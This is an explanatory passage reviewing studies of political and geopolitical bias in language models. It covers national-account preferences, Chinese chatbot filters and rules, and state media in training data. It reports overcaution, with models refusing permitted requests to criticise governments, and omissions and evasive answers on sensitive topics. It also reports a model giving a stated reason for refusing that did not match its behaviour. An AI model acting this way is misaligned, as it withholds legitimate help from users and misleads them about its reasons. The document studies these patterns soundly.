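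This choice may reflect more than loyalty to a country. In the Greek war example, a model might choose the American account because it is more specific: it names a policy and its aims, while the Soviet one refers vaguely to "certain Western powers". In other disputes, one account may be closer to the truth. The researchers also never reversed the order of the two accounts, so a preference for the first or second position could have affected the results.

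The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick from the United States, Qwen2.5 72B from China and GigaChat-Max from Russia. Each model answered three times per event. The table gives the results for the 14 events that involved the United States and China, so each percentage is based on 42 answers.

| Model | Chose US account | Chose Chinese account | Chose US account, with debiasing line | Chose US account, with countries named | "Both incorrect", correct labels → swapped labels |
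|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0% | 19.0% | 83.3% | 71.4% | 7.1% → 42.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.6% | 23.8% | 23.8% | 38.1% | 26.2% → 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31.0% | 21.4% | 35.7% | 23.8% | 0% → 66.7% |
| GigaChat-Max | 71.4% | 14.3% | 66.7% | 14.3% | 0% → 14.3% |

All four models chose the American account more often than the Chinese one, though the difference was slight for Qwen, a Chinese model. Llama and Qwen most often answered that both accounts were equally correct. GigaChat, a Russian model, chose the American account on 64% of the events involving the US and the Soviet Union, and the Soviet account on 28%. It also preferred the British and Chinese accounts to the Soviet ones. On their project page, *Uncovering Geopolitical Bias in Large Language Models*, the researchers call it shocking that even Russian and Chinese models prefer American viewpoints.

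The researchers next named the country behind each account to test whether the models were responding to the text or to the country. GigaChat no longer favored the United States, and it called the accounts equally correct in 61.9% of its answers. This suggests that its earlier choices reflected the wording or content of the American texts more than a preference for the United States itself. GPT-4o-mini mostly kept its preference.

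The researchers then swapped the labels. In the Greek example, a model would read about the Truman Doctrine as the Soviet position and about Western interference as the American one. A model that followed the text would choose the same account as before, while one that followed the label would switch. In many answers, the models instead called both accounts incorrect or misleading. This was a reasonable answer, because an account credited to the wrong government is misleading, though the researchers suggest that the models may have been confused. Because of these answers, the test can't show how much the country's name affected the models' choices.

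Asking the models for an unbiased answer that did not rely on stereotypes had little effect. When the researchers added this line to the prompt, the number of times each model chose the American account over the Chinese one changed by only one or two out of 42. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen chose the American account more often, and the other two models chose it less often. The researchers describe the effect more favorably in the paper's appendix, writing that the line often, though not consistently, led to more "equally correct" answers. The strongest example is Qwen on the 11 British–Soviet events, where it chose the British account four times instead of six and called the accounts equal five times instead of three. But on the 25 American–Soviet events, GPT-4o-mini chose the American account 20 times instead of 19.

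The models could follow an instruction that named a side. When told to answer as "a Chinese patriot", all four chose the Chinese account in at least 92.9% of their answers about the United States and China. A request to be unbiased does not identify the bias, so it gives a model that treats the American account as fact no basis for changing its answer.

Salnikov and colleagues also translated the prompts into Russian, French and simplified Chinese, and concluded that language made only a marginal difference. This appears to contradict the studies of leaders and political figures. But with so few events, some of the differences they call marginal are sizeable. On the 14 events involving the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the Chinese account three times when prompted in English and six times in Chinese. Qwen shifted in the opposite direction, choosing the American account four times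 in English and seven times in Chinese.

The task may also explain the difference. A model that describes a politician from memory has to supply the facts and wording, and it tends to draw on text in the language of the question. Here the prompt supplied both accounts, and the Chinese versions were machine translations of the English ones. The prompt therefore contained the same arguments in either language, and the model had less to supply.

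### Do models reflect their creators?

Buyl and colleagues conclude that a model's ideology reflects the worldview of its creators. Some of their results fit this. The people whom Chinese models rated much lower than American models did were largely opponents of the Chinese government. Teuken, a German model whose developers wanted it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do, stood out at the progressive end of the range in French and Spanish. But these differences alone do not show that the creators' views caused them.

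The study covered few developers, including five American companies, four Chinese companies and three Russian developers. Only two models represented the Arabic countries, Jais from the United Arab Emirates and Silma from Saudi Arabia, yet they produced the largest regional difference. They were also among the smaller models in the study, so their results could partly reflect size. Using thousands of political figures makes the scores for these 19 models more precise, but it can't show how another Saudi developer's model would behave.

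Models from developers in the same country also differ. When the researchers compared American models in English, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people associated with inclusion, equality and sustainability. xAI's Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty, centralised authority and economic self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled Grok, while Meta's resembled Gemini.

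This order reversed in Hall's late-summer 2025 rerun of the survey of American readers, which placed Grok to the left of Gemini. If models reflected their companies' worldviews, the order should be fairly stable unless those views changed. The two studies used different models and tasks (one scored descriptions of people and the other asked about policies), but the reversal still makes it risky to infer a company's politics from either result.

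Chinese models also differed from one another when answering in Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable than its Chinese competitors to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was more favourable to people associated with economic strategy and central planning. The two also differed from the Chinese group in opposite directions in their support for the United States and Europe against China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that these differences arise because Baidu aims at the domestic market while Alibaba wants to do well on international leaderboards. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. If it is correct, the models reflect their intended customers more than their creators' beliefs.

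The effect of the developer's country is hard to separate from the effect of the question's language, because the models support different languages. YandexGPT supports only Russian and English, while Claude supports all six languages. Each regional average combines every language in which the region's models answered, so Russian-language answers make up a much larger share of the average for Russian models than of the average for Western models. Some of the apparent effect of country is therefore an effect of language. Comparing all 19 models in English, the one language they share, would remove this problem.

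Comparing models in a single language would not remove the effect of their training text. Buyl and colleagues note that Russian documents may make up a larger part of YandexGPT's training data, which could affect its answers in English too. The developer chooses that mix, but it may do so to serve Russian-speaking customers and end up with a political slant it never considered. The researchers did not try to identify causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they built their models.

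The other two studies give only weak support for an effect of the developer's country. GigaChat did not side with the Soviet Union, and Qwen did not side with China. In English, DeepSeek and Qwen favoured democratic leaders over authoritarian ones by a wider margin than four of the five American models did. But these tests covered many governments and old conflicts, so they could miss a slant confined to subjects especially sensitive for Beijing, such as Hong Kong's opposition and Chinese dissidents. The evidence for an effect is strongest on those subjects.

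Newer versions have since replaced the models tested in all three studies. The difference between Chinese and English answers has the best evidence of persisting, because Waight and colleagues found it again in 2026 in GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both models are American, so the result concerns the language of the question, not the developer's country. In the Washington Post's 2026 test, models did not divide by the developer's country, at least on American domestic politics. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro fell between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

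## Refusals, omissions and filters on political questions

Buyl and colleagues discarded refusals before scoring how models describe political figures. This can remove much of the evidence of bias on subjects that are sensitive for Beijing, where models from different countries differ most. If a model refuses to discuss a jailed dissident but readily describes the achievements of the government that jailed him, its answers favour that government overall, even if every sentence is true.

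### How an answer goes missing

A model taught in post-training to refuse certain requests also declines others that resemble them, and developers can't fully control which ones. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so they can also appear in products that other companies build on the model.

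A model can also reply at length but leave out key information, or dispute the question. When Pan and Xu asked one Chinese model about government internet censorship, it replied that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law and did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Zhang (2025), in *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, asked three Chinese chatbots why the Communist Party suppresses dissent. ByteDance's Doubao treated the question as misinformation, and Baidu's Ernie denied that the party suppresses dissent.

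Disputing a premise is the right response when the premise is false, so researchers have to check the facts before they call such an answer slanted. Omissions are also harder to count than refusals, because they contain no apology that a program could search for. A reader who doesn't know about the Great Firewall has no reason to notice that it is missing from an answer.

Finally, a separate program can block the user's question or the model's answer. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) looked for such filters in five Chinese chatbot services. In March 2025, the researchers asked each service 80 politically sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and repeated every question five times. They compared the data each service sent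 to the browser with what appeared on screen.

All five services blocked some questions before the model began to answer, and cut off or replaced some answers it had already started. Three also blocked some requests after a web search had returned results. When the researchers asked Qwen in English who leads China, the model correctly named Xi Jinping, with no slant, but the service then replaced the answer with a content warning.

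| Service (company) | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat (Baidu) | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3 | 5 | 6 |

(Questions out of 80 that the service's filter blocked in at least one of five attempts.)

Companies under the same law filtered very different amounts. The researchers counted only the filter's blocks, not the model's own refusals and evasions, so Doubao's low numbers don't show that it answered freely.

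Four of the services blocked the same questions in all five attempts. Blocks on answers were much less consistent because they depend on the words the model happens to produce. Of 349 questions whose answers a service blocked at least once, only 29 had their answers blocked every time, so one user may see an answer that another does not.

Users often can't tell a filter from a refusal. Doubao displays its filter's apology as an ordinary reply, and DeepSeek gave no warning when it blocked a question.

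### China's rules for public chatbots

These filters help companies meet legal duties. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research and development that the public cannot use. Services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that, among other things, incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. A company that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities.

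A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The Measures call this filing, but Pan and Xu describe it as government approval that companies need before release. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) states that a generative AI product needs two filings, one with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the central internet regulator, and one with its provincial office. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that 796 services had completed filing by 28 February 2026 and another 481 applications or functions had registered. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

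A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has set out how to test these services since November 2025. Each company prepares at least 500 questions its model must refuse and at least 500 it must not refuse. The forbidden questions cover 17 risks, from inciting subversion to gender discrimination. The permitted ones must include questions about China's political system, image, history and heroic martyrs. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each set. The model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones.

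A developer therefore can't comply by having its model refuse every question about China. The model must discuss the political system, but at least 90% of its sampled output must be free of listed risks, including harm to the national image. The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give favourable or evasive answers. The standard could make answers more slanted while reducing refusals, which would look like an improvement in a study that counted only refusals.

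Under the standard, companies must also reject any source of training text in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and must screen users' questions with keywords, classifiers or similar tools. The standard suggests a keyword list of at least 10,000 entries, updated weekly. Its English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, think it is unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter measures on companies that compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

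Regulators do act against companies, though not only over politics. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first phase of a 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. The total does not separate out political cases.

### Chinese and foreign models on the same 145 questions

If these rules affect the models, Chinese models should hold back more on topics the government censors than on other topics. Pan and Xu tested this in a February 2026 paper in *PNAS Nexus*, using 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the topics from events the government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages the government had blocked individually. The results therefore cover topics on which censorship was likely, and are weak evidence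 of how often these models refuse political questions in general.

The Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek, and the American models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and an "uncensored" version of Llama 2. The researchers generally asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, in random order. They counted a reply as a refusal if it was under 100 characters long and contained a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know", so a brief, honest admission of ignorance would also count.

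When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o never did.

The Chinese models also gave shorter answers. BaiChuan's averaged 172 characters, the lowest of the nine models. The Chinese models' answers were still shorter on average after the researchers removed refusals, so short refusals don't fully explain the difference.

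Pan and Xu then counted answers that were "completely inaccurate", meaning they lacked the key facts. For example, an answer about the journalist Gao Yu had to mention her profession and her arrest. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek had the highest rate of such answers, about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. BaiChuan's rate was only 8.3%, but it refused most of the questions, so it gave fewer answers that could be wrong. If that figure is a share of all its responses, including refusals, about one in five of the answers it did give was completely inaccurate.

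The accuracy results are less reliable than the refusal rates. The researchers' scoring agreed with human judgements 83% of the time, which is too imprecise to distinguish 8% from 10%. Wrong answers can also come from gaps in the training data. A model trained on little text about Liu may invent a biography even if nobody trained it to hide the real one.

Pan and Xu tested whether Chinese models refuse more because they are less capable, or because their developers have different customers in mind. They looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on topics that the government lets people discuss, such as regulations and top leaders. They chose the topics by judgement and confirmed that Baidu's censored search engine had information about them. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions. Lower capability would have affected these answers too, so it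 can't explain most of the difference in refusals.

This comparison is less useful for ruling out the training text as a cause. Chinese censors remove material about protests and dissidents in particular, so a model trained on Chinese websites would have larger gaps on those subjects. Comparing languages is a better test, because gaps in Chinese text should also affect American models, mainly when they answer in Chinese.

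Every model refused more in Chinese than in English, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The most likely reason is that refusals follow the developer's rules. A developer that must keep its model away from a subject has to do so in every language the service supports, and the 2025 standard makes this explicit by requiring test questions in each one. The filters also differed little between languages. DeepSeek's blocked 30 questions in simplified Chinese and 28 in English.

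A larger share of Chinese training text could still affect a Chinese model's English answers, as Russian text might affect YandexGPT's. But gaps in the training text would more likely produce vague or wrong answers than a stock apology, so they are a weak explanation for refusal rates as high as BaiChuan's.

Pan and Xu warn that their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. They compared existing models at particular times, and those models differ in many ways besides the law that applies to their developers. The version of ChatGLM they tested was based on a release from before the Measures took effect, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. This hints that the Measures had an effect, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins may explain the difference instead.

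### Requests to criticise governments

Most of these models date from 2023, and the newest from early 2025. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the study that compared protest flyers about Trump and Xi, tested newer models in March 2026. Two DeepSeek models refused 30% and 35% of requests for material criticising the authorities in five countries with restrictive speech laws. These rates are close to the 36% that Pan and Xu found for DeepSeek, but the tasks were too different to show a trend, since Pan and Xu mostly asked for information and the Board asked for political criticism.

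The Board tested ten models from six companies on five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each place, the targets were a named leader, a high office, a ruling institution or party, and the government as a whole. The Board asked each model five times for a protest flyer and five times for a satirical limerick about each target. It sent all requests in English from an internet address in Australia and turned off the cloud providers' optional content filters, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves.

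On average, the models refused 34% of these requests for the restrictive countries and 14% for the permissive ones. The rate for China was 45% (Calvert 2026, *Chilling Political Dissent*). These figures include some evasions as well as open refusals, because a neutral or flattering flyer or limerick counted as a refusal. The Board labeled the replies with an automatic classifier, which agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample.

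The averages conceal wide differences. Here are the rates for eight of the ten models:

| Model | Permissive countries | Restrictive countries | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% | 43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% | 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0 |
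| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 0 |

("Claude Sonnet 4" is version 4.5, and "DeepSeek-V3" is version 3.2.)

GPT-5.2 refused fairly often but treated the two groups of countries almost equally. Google's two models behaved quite differently, so knowing the developer alone would not have predicted the result. Llama and Gemini 3 Pro had slightly wider gaps between the two groups than either DeepSeek model. American models that readily supply facts about Chinese politics may therefore still refuse to help a user criticise China's leaders.

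The Board also estimated the effect of restrictive laws while allowing for differences between models, countries and targets. The odds of refusal were about 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries (a log-odds difference of 2.16). The raw averages give a ratio of only about 3.2 because they mix models that refuse often with models that never refuse. The 8.6 figure is imprecise because the data cover just ten countries, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1.

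Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust whose trustees are separate from the company. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was one of the models tested. The Board states that Meta had no role in the research and that the Board commissioned an independent review from Duco Advisors. The findings do not obviously favour Meta, since Llama had one of the widest gaps.

When the Board asked for opinions instead of flyers and limericks, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of countries. DeepSeek's models almost never refused, but they usually took China's side when asked whether its leaders and institutions had done a good job, deserved support or gave people good reasons to protest. DeepSeek-V3 did so in all 60 of its answers and DeepSeek-R1 in 84% of 56, compared with 2% of 60 for Grok 4 Fast.

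### Law, safety or training text

A model's stated reason for a reply is poor evidence of what caused it. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against Turkey's President Erdoğan and wrote that its rule covered "any political figure, regardless of country", but it produced all five flyers requested against Trump and all five against King Charles. The same caution applies to replies that suggest models defer to foreign law. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, refused to write a flyer against the king of Thailand on the ground that it could not violate the country's *lèse-majesté* laws, which punish insults to the monarchy.

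The refusals don't follow the law closely either. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each wrote all five flyers against Erdoğan, although the Board chose Turkey because it enforces laws against criticizing the authorities. Expressing a negative opinion of a leader can also be illegal in the restrictive countries, yet the models were no more reluctant to give opinions about those countries' leaders than about others.

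Safety training is a better explanation for some of these results. Developers train models to avoid helping users put themselves in danger, and protesting is more dangerous in Saudi Arabia than in Chile. Most models refused requests for flyers, which people could use at a protest, more often than requests for limericks. Models also tended to advise against protesting in restrictive countries. The reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of those answers, compared with 12% of the answers advising against protesting in permissive countries.

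The wording of the flyer requests may have strengthened this effect. Each one began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned. The researchers were in Australia, but a model normally receives only the text of a request, and this text suggested that the user was about to protest in Beijing or Riyadh, where caution is more defensible. The Board warns that people organising a protest in Brisbane against the Chinese government might get less help from these models, but it did not test such a request.

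Training text is another possible cause. Articles about criticism of the Thai king often report arrests, so a model might learn to treat the subject as dangerous even if its developer never instructed it to. Censorship and state-coordinated media could also reduce the amount of criticism of some governments in the training text.

The refusals about Taiwan are hard to explain by legal restrictions or danger to the user, because Taiwan has strong protections for speech. Yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive countries. Deference to Beijing is also an unlikely reason for refusing to attack President Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing opposes. More likely, the model treated Taiwan as a sensitive subject whichever side the user was on. It could have learned this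 from its training text or from post-training.

The Board can't separate these explanations, because the countries that punish criticism are also the ones where protest is dangerous and people publish less criticism. It suspects that the weaker differences come from training text and the more consistent ones from post-training, but it looked only at the models' output and says it cannot determine the cause. Suzor, a member of the Board, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checks by developers, rather than deliberate censorship, could explain many of the effects.

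Changing the location of the protest would help explain why a model refuses to write a flyer against Xi. If it refused for a protest in Beijing but wrote one for a protest in Brisbane, the likely reason would be local law or the user's safety. If it refused both, the reason would be the subject itself.

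## State-controlled media in training data

Waight and colleagues' paper, published in *Nature* in May 2026, starts from the training text rather than the models' output, which was all the Oversight Board could examine. It connects six studies, five on China and one on 37 other countries, to trace how a government's control of the media can affect models built abroad by developers who have no dealings with that government.

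China was a suitable case because the researchers could identify some of its state-coordinated media, their term for news text that the government scripts or selects, whichever outlet publishes it. Their first collection held 530,694 articles, published in party and commercial newspapers from 2012 to 2022, that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The second held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. Alibaba developed the app, reportedly with the Communist Party's Publicity Department.

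### State text in an open collection

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training text, so the researchers first looked in CulturaX, an open collection made by cleaning and combining versions of Common Crawl. Its Chinese part has about 189 million documents. They split each document into overlapping runs of five words and counted how many runs it shared with each state-coordinated article. When no run occurs twice in the same document, the similarity score is

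shared runs / √(runs in document A × runs in document B)

Two documents of 500 runs each that share 100 runs score 100/500, or 0.2, which was the cut-off for a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 86% of the pairs, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other assistant judged that this was true of 95%.

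This test matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, to state-coordinated media. The share was higher among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, such as Xi Jinping or the National People's Congress, ranging from 3.3% to 24%. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

The researchers found 41 times as many state-coordinated documents as pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The Wikipedia count includes only pages on Wikipedia's own site, not copies of its articles elsewhere. When the researchers made the fairer comparison by searching for Wikipedia's text with the same matching method, the ratio fell to about 12, which is still large.

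Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches include a biotech company's site, a machinery manufacturer's site and a site for reading novels. Most matching pages repeat passages, not whole articles. The researchers think more of the matches come from official phrases spreading across the Chinese internet than from crawlers visiting the newspapers' own sites.

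This evidence establishes only that the text was available to developers, not whether any company trained on it or whether it changed any model's answers.

### Phrases that commercial models can finish

A model can sometimes recite text that it saw often in training. Waight and colleagues used this to investigate what closed models were trained on. They used a regression to pick out the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most typical of state-coordinated media and the 1,000 most typical of the rest of the CulturaX dataset. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real one. They counted a phrase as memorised if fewer than 40% of the characters had to be changed to turn one continuation into the other.

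One opening came from a stock sentence about following Xi Jinping's thought, and the model completed it exactly, including the party slogans "Four Confidences" and "Two Upholds". The general web phrases were formulaic too. Several that the models completed were website disclaimers, such as a notice that republishing an article does not mean endorsing it.

The five models, from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. They completed the general phrases no more often. These figures don't measure the share of state media in the training text, because the researchers chose the phrases a model would be most likely to remember. Lowering the cut-off from 40% to 20% roughly halved the rates.

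Models completed the state phrases at least as often as the general ones, even though the state phrases were harder to guess. The researchers measured how predictable the phrases were because official language is repetitive, so models might have completed them by guessing. They looked up how each ten-word opening continues in a sample of Chinese web text and calculated the entropy of the continuations, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of cases with a given continuation. An opening that always continues the same way scores 0, and a higher score means the continuation is harder to guess. The median was 0.84 for the state phrases and 0.002 for the general ones.

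So these models very probably saw the phrases in training. But slogans also appear on pages that mock them, and a model's reciting one does not show how it will answer when asked whether China is a democracy.

### Retraining a model on scripted news

The ideal experiment would be to train a commercial model twice, once with state media and once without. But nobody outside the companies knows exactly how these models are trained, and training many large models from scratch would cost too much. Waight and colleagues instead continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on Chinese documents. This open-weight base model from Meta has 13 billion parameters, and its original training text contained very little Chinese.

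The researchers made three versions of the model. They trained the first on government-scripted news and the second on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. They trained the third on random Chinese web pages of similar length from CulturaX, after removing anything resembling state-coordinated media. They then gave all three versions and the original model the same brief post-training on 6,706 examples, mostly in English.

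The researchers asked 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o, as judge, compared each version's answer with the original model's and picked the one more favourable to China. A version no different from the original would win half the time. After 6,400 training examples, the version trained on scripted news won almost 80% of comparisons. The other two also won more than half, but less often. Here is how the four models answered one question after the full 64,000 examples:

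| Chinese text added | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Web pages | Yes, a state led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, a hybrid system that separates party and government |
| Scripted news | No, a democracy of a socialist kind |

Other answers showed a less clear pattern. When asked whether local elections in China are fair, all four models said yes to some degree. The model trained on unscripted news also listed several problems, while the one trained on ordinary web pages described a multi-party system, which China does not have.

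The gap between scripted and unscripted news is the most informative result here. Both sets came from state-controlled Chinese newspapers and covered similar subjects in the same years, so the general tone of the Chinese press cannot easily explain why one had a larger effect on the model. However, the subjects were matched only loosely, using topics as broad as "business and finance" or "local politics".

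The 80% figure deserves less weight. Each example held at most 512 tokens, so the 6,400 examples totaled at most about 3.3 million tokens, a tiny amount for pretraining. These examples had such a large effect partly because the model was weak in Chinese and partly because text seen late in training tends to influence a model more. One of the journal's referees objected that commercial developers mix government text with neutral and critical material, and that a small model trained on almost nothing but propaganda will repeat it. The researchers agreed that the experiment was only suggestive, but replied that the government's share of Chinese web text on sensitive subjects is not small.

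The two comparison collections help with part of the objection. All three versions received the same amount of Chinese text at the same late stage of training, so the timing cannot explain the differences between them. It can explain much of the effect's overall size, so the 80% figure can't be assumed to apply to ChatGPT.

The pattern held when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. It weakened when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese, a sign that post-training matters too. Some researchers think slant mostly arises at that stage.

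### Why the language of a question can reveal training text

The researchers also asked the retrained model the questions about China in other languages. The added Chinese documents, which were in simplified characters, had the strongest effect in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share more tokens with simplified Chinese, and a weaker effect in Korean, which shares fewer. English answers also changed, but less than Chinese ones.

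A likely reason is that training on a token adjusts the parameters that process it. Japanese uses many Chinese characters, so a Japanese question passes through more of the adjusted parameters than a Spanish one. Earlier research that the paper cites found that some parameters matter mainly for particular groups of languages, and that models give more consistent factual answers across languages that share more vocabulary.

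Outsiders can test a closed model by asking it the same question in Chinese and in English. Asking in English makes GPT-4o rely less on the Chinese documents in its training data, which outsiders cannot remove. The company and the parameters are the same in both languages. If state media has biased the Chinese text about China's politics, the Chinese answer should be more favourable to China than the English one.

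The test also needs questions about other countries, because Chinese answers tend to be warmer on average. General warmth would raise ratings on every subject, but Chinese state media should raise them mainly for China and perhaps for countries friendly to it.

A difference between a model's answers in two languages is more informative than the lack of one. DeepSeek-R1 gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions, in English as well as Chinese, so comparing its English and Chinese answers would miss most of that slant. A company could also remove the difference by automatically translating every question into English first, even though the state media would still be in the training text.

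The researchers tried the method on a subject with little ideology, the ages at which governments recommend childhood vaccinations. They asked three models about the schedules of 59 countries in each country's main language. Where the official age differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the country's own age in an estimated 8% of cases when 60% of the language's speakers lived in that country, and in nearly 17% when 98% did. Official documents seem to influence the model more when few other countries write in the language. Even so, the models most often gave the American age, whatever the language.

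### The same questions in Chinese and English

For the main test, Waight and colleagues wrote questions about leaders, institutions and political systems, such as whether a named leader is a dictator or whether a parliament represents the people. GPT-3.5 answered each question in both languages. The researchers translated the answers so that both answers in each pair were in the same language. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese then chose the answer that was more positive about its subject, without knowing the original language of either. The team registered the questions and design in advance.

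On the 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other subjects, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, although the Chinese answer clearly won on some of these questions and clearly lost on others. The 52.8% average rules out the Chinese answers being much warmer in general, but not differences over particular countries.

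A larger round used a model as judge, with 828 questions about six countries. These are the results for China:

| Model | Chinese answer judged more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

The models showed no consistent preference on questions about the United States and Britain. On questions about Russia and North Korea, the Chinese answer won between 53.5% and 77.8% of the time, depending on the model and country. Chinese state media often defends friendly governments, so the researchers' account would predict some spillover of this kind.

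GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude 3 Opus judged the Claude models, so the method is open to Hall's criticism of companies grading their own products. But the results barely changed when the researchers used human labels for a sample of the pairs to correct for the judges' errors.

The percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a model that added one positive adjective to every Chinese answer could score 100%. The gap was larger in each company's bigger model. This fits with other research showing that bigger models memorise more of their training text, but it doesn't prove that they absorb more propaganda.

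Because questions written by political scientists may not resemble what people ask, the researchers also tested questions from real users. They took 822 Chinese-language requests that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu. They gave the models each one in Chinese and in English translation. Every model again answered more favourably in Chinese.

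WildChat also gives some idea of how people encounter this slant. The researchers estimate that about 1.7% of its Chinese conversations concern Chinese politics. In a hand-labelled sample of 98 of those, users asked ChatGPT to write something in nearly half, often a school essay or a text for work, and asked for information or an opinion in about 30%. A slanted essay may reach readers who never used a chatbot. But WildChat's users had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access, and one referee doubted that they were typical of Chinese-speaking users.

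None of these comparisons can separate the effect of government scripts from that of sincere patriotism. Chinese people may write more kindly about their own country than foreigners do, and a model trained on their unprompted opinions would also be more favourable in Chinese. The Llama experiment partly supports this, since ordinary Chinese web pages made that model more favourable too. But the government censors the Chinese internet, so those pages lack the criticism that censors deleted, and their effect may not come entirely from sincere opinion.

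### Press freedom in 37 countries

If patriotism alone explained the bias, models should flatter most countries in those countries' own languages, whether or not the press there is free. Waight and colleagues tested this in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Vietnam qualifies, but Spanish-speaking countries do not, because no single government could control most of what people write in Spanish. They measured press freedom with the index from the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

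The team adapted its questions to each country, about 134 per country, and put them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet in both English and the national language. According to *Cross-National Audit*, the team's online guide to the study, the judge model saw each pair of answers in both languages and chose the answer that reflected better on the country.

The less free a country's press, the more often models answered more favorably about that country in its own language than in the comparison language. For countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favorable, or those in the national language were slightly harsher. This is evidence against patriotism alone as the explanation, since Swedes and Danes presumably like their countries too, yet models do not praise Sweden more in Swedish.

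The researchers tested whether the pattern came from their method. It held when they used Spanish instead of English for comparison, and mostly held with Chinese, except in Claude 3 Sonnet. Other measures of media freedom gave similar results. The pattern largely vanished when they asked about the United States and China in each national language, so the models are not simply more complimentary in the languages of less free countries. The effect was much weaker for questions about named leaders, particularly in the Claude models, which tended to avoid judging politicians.

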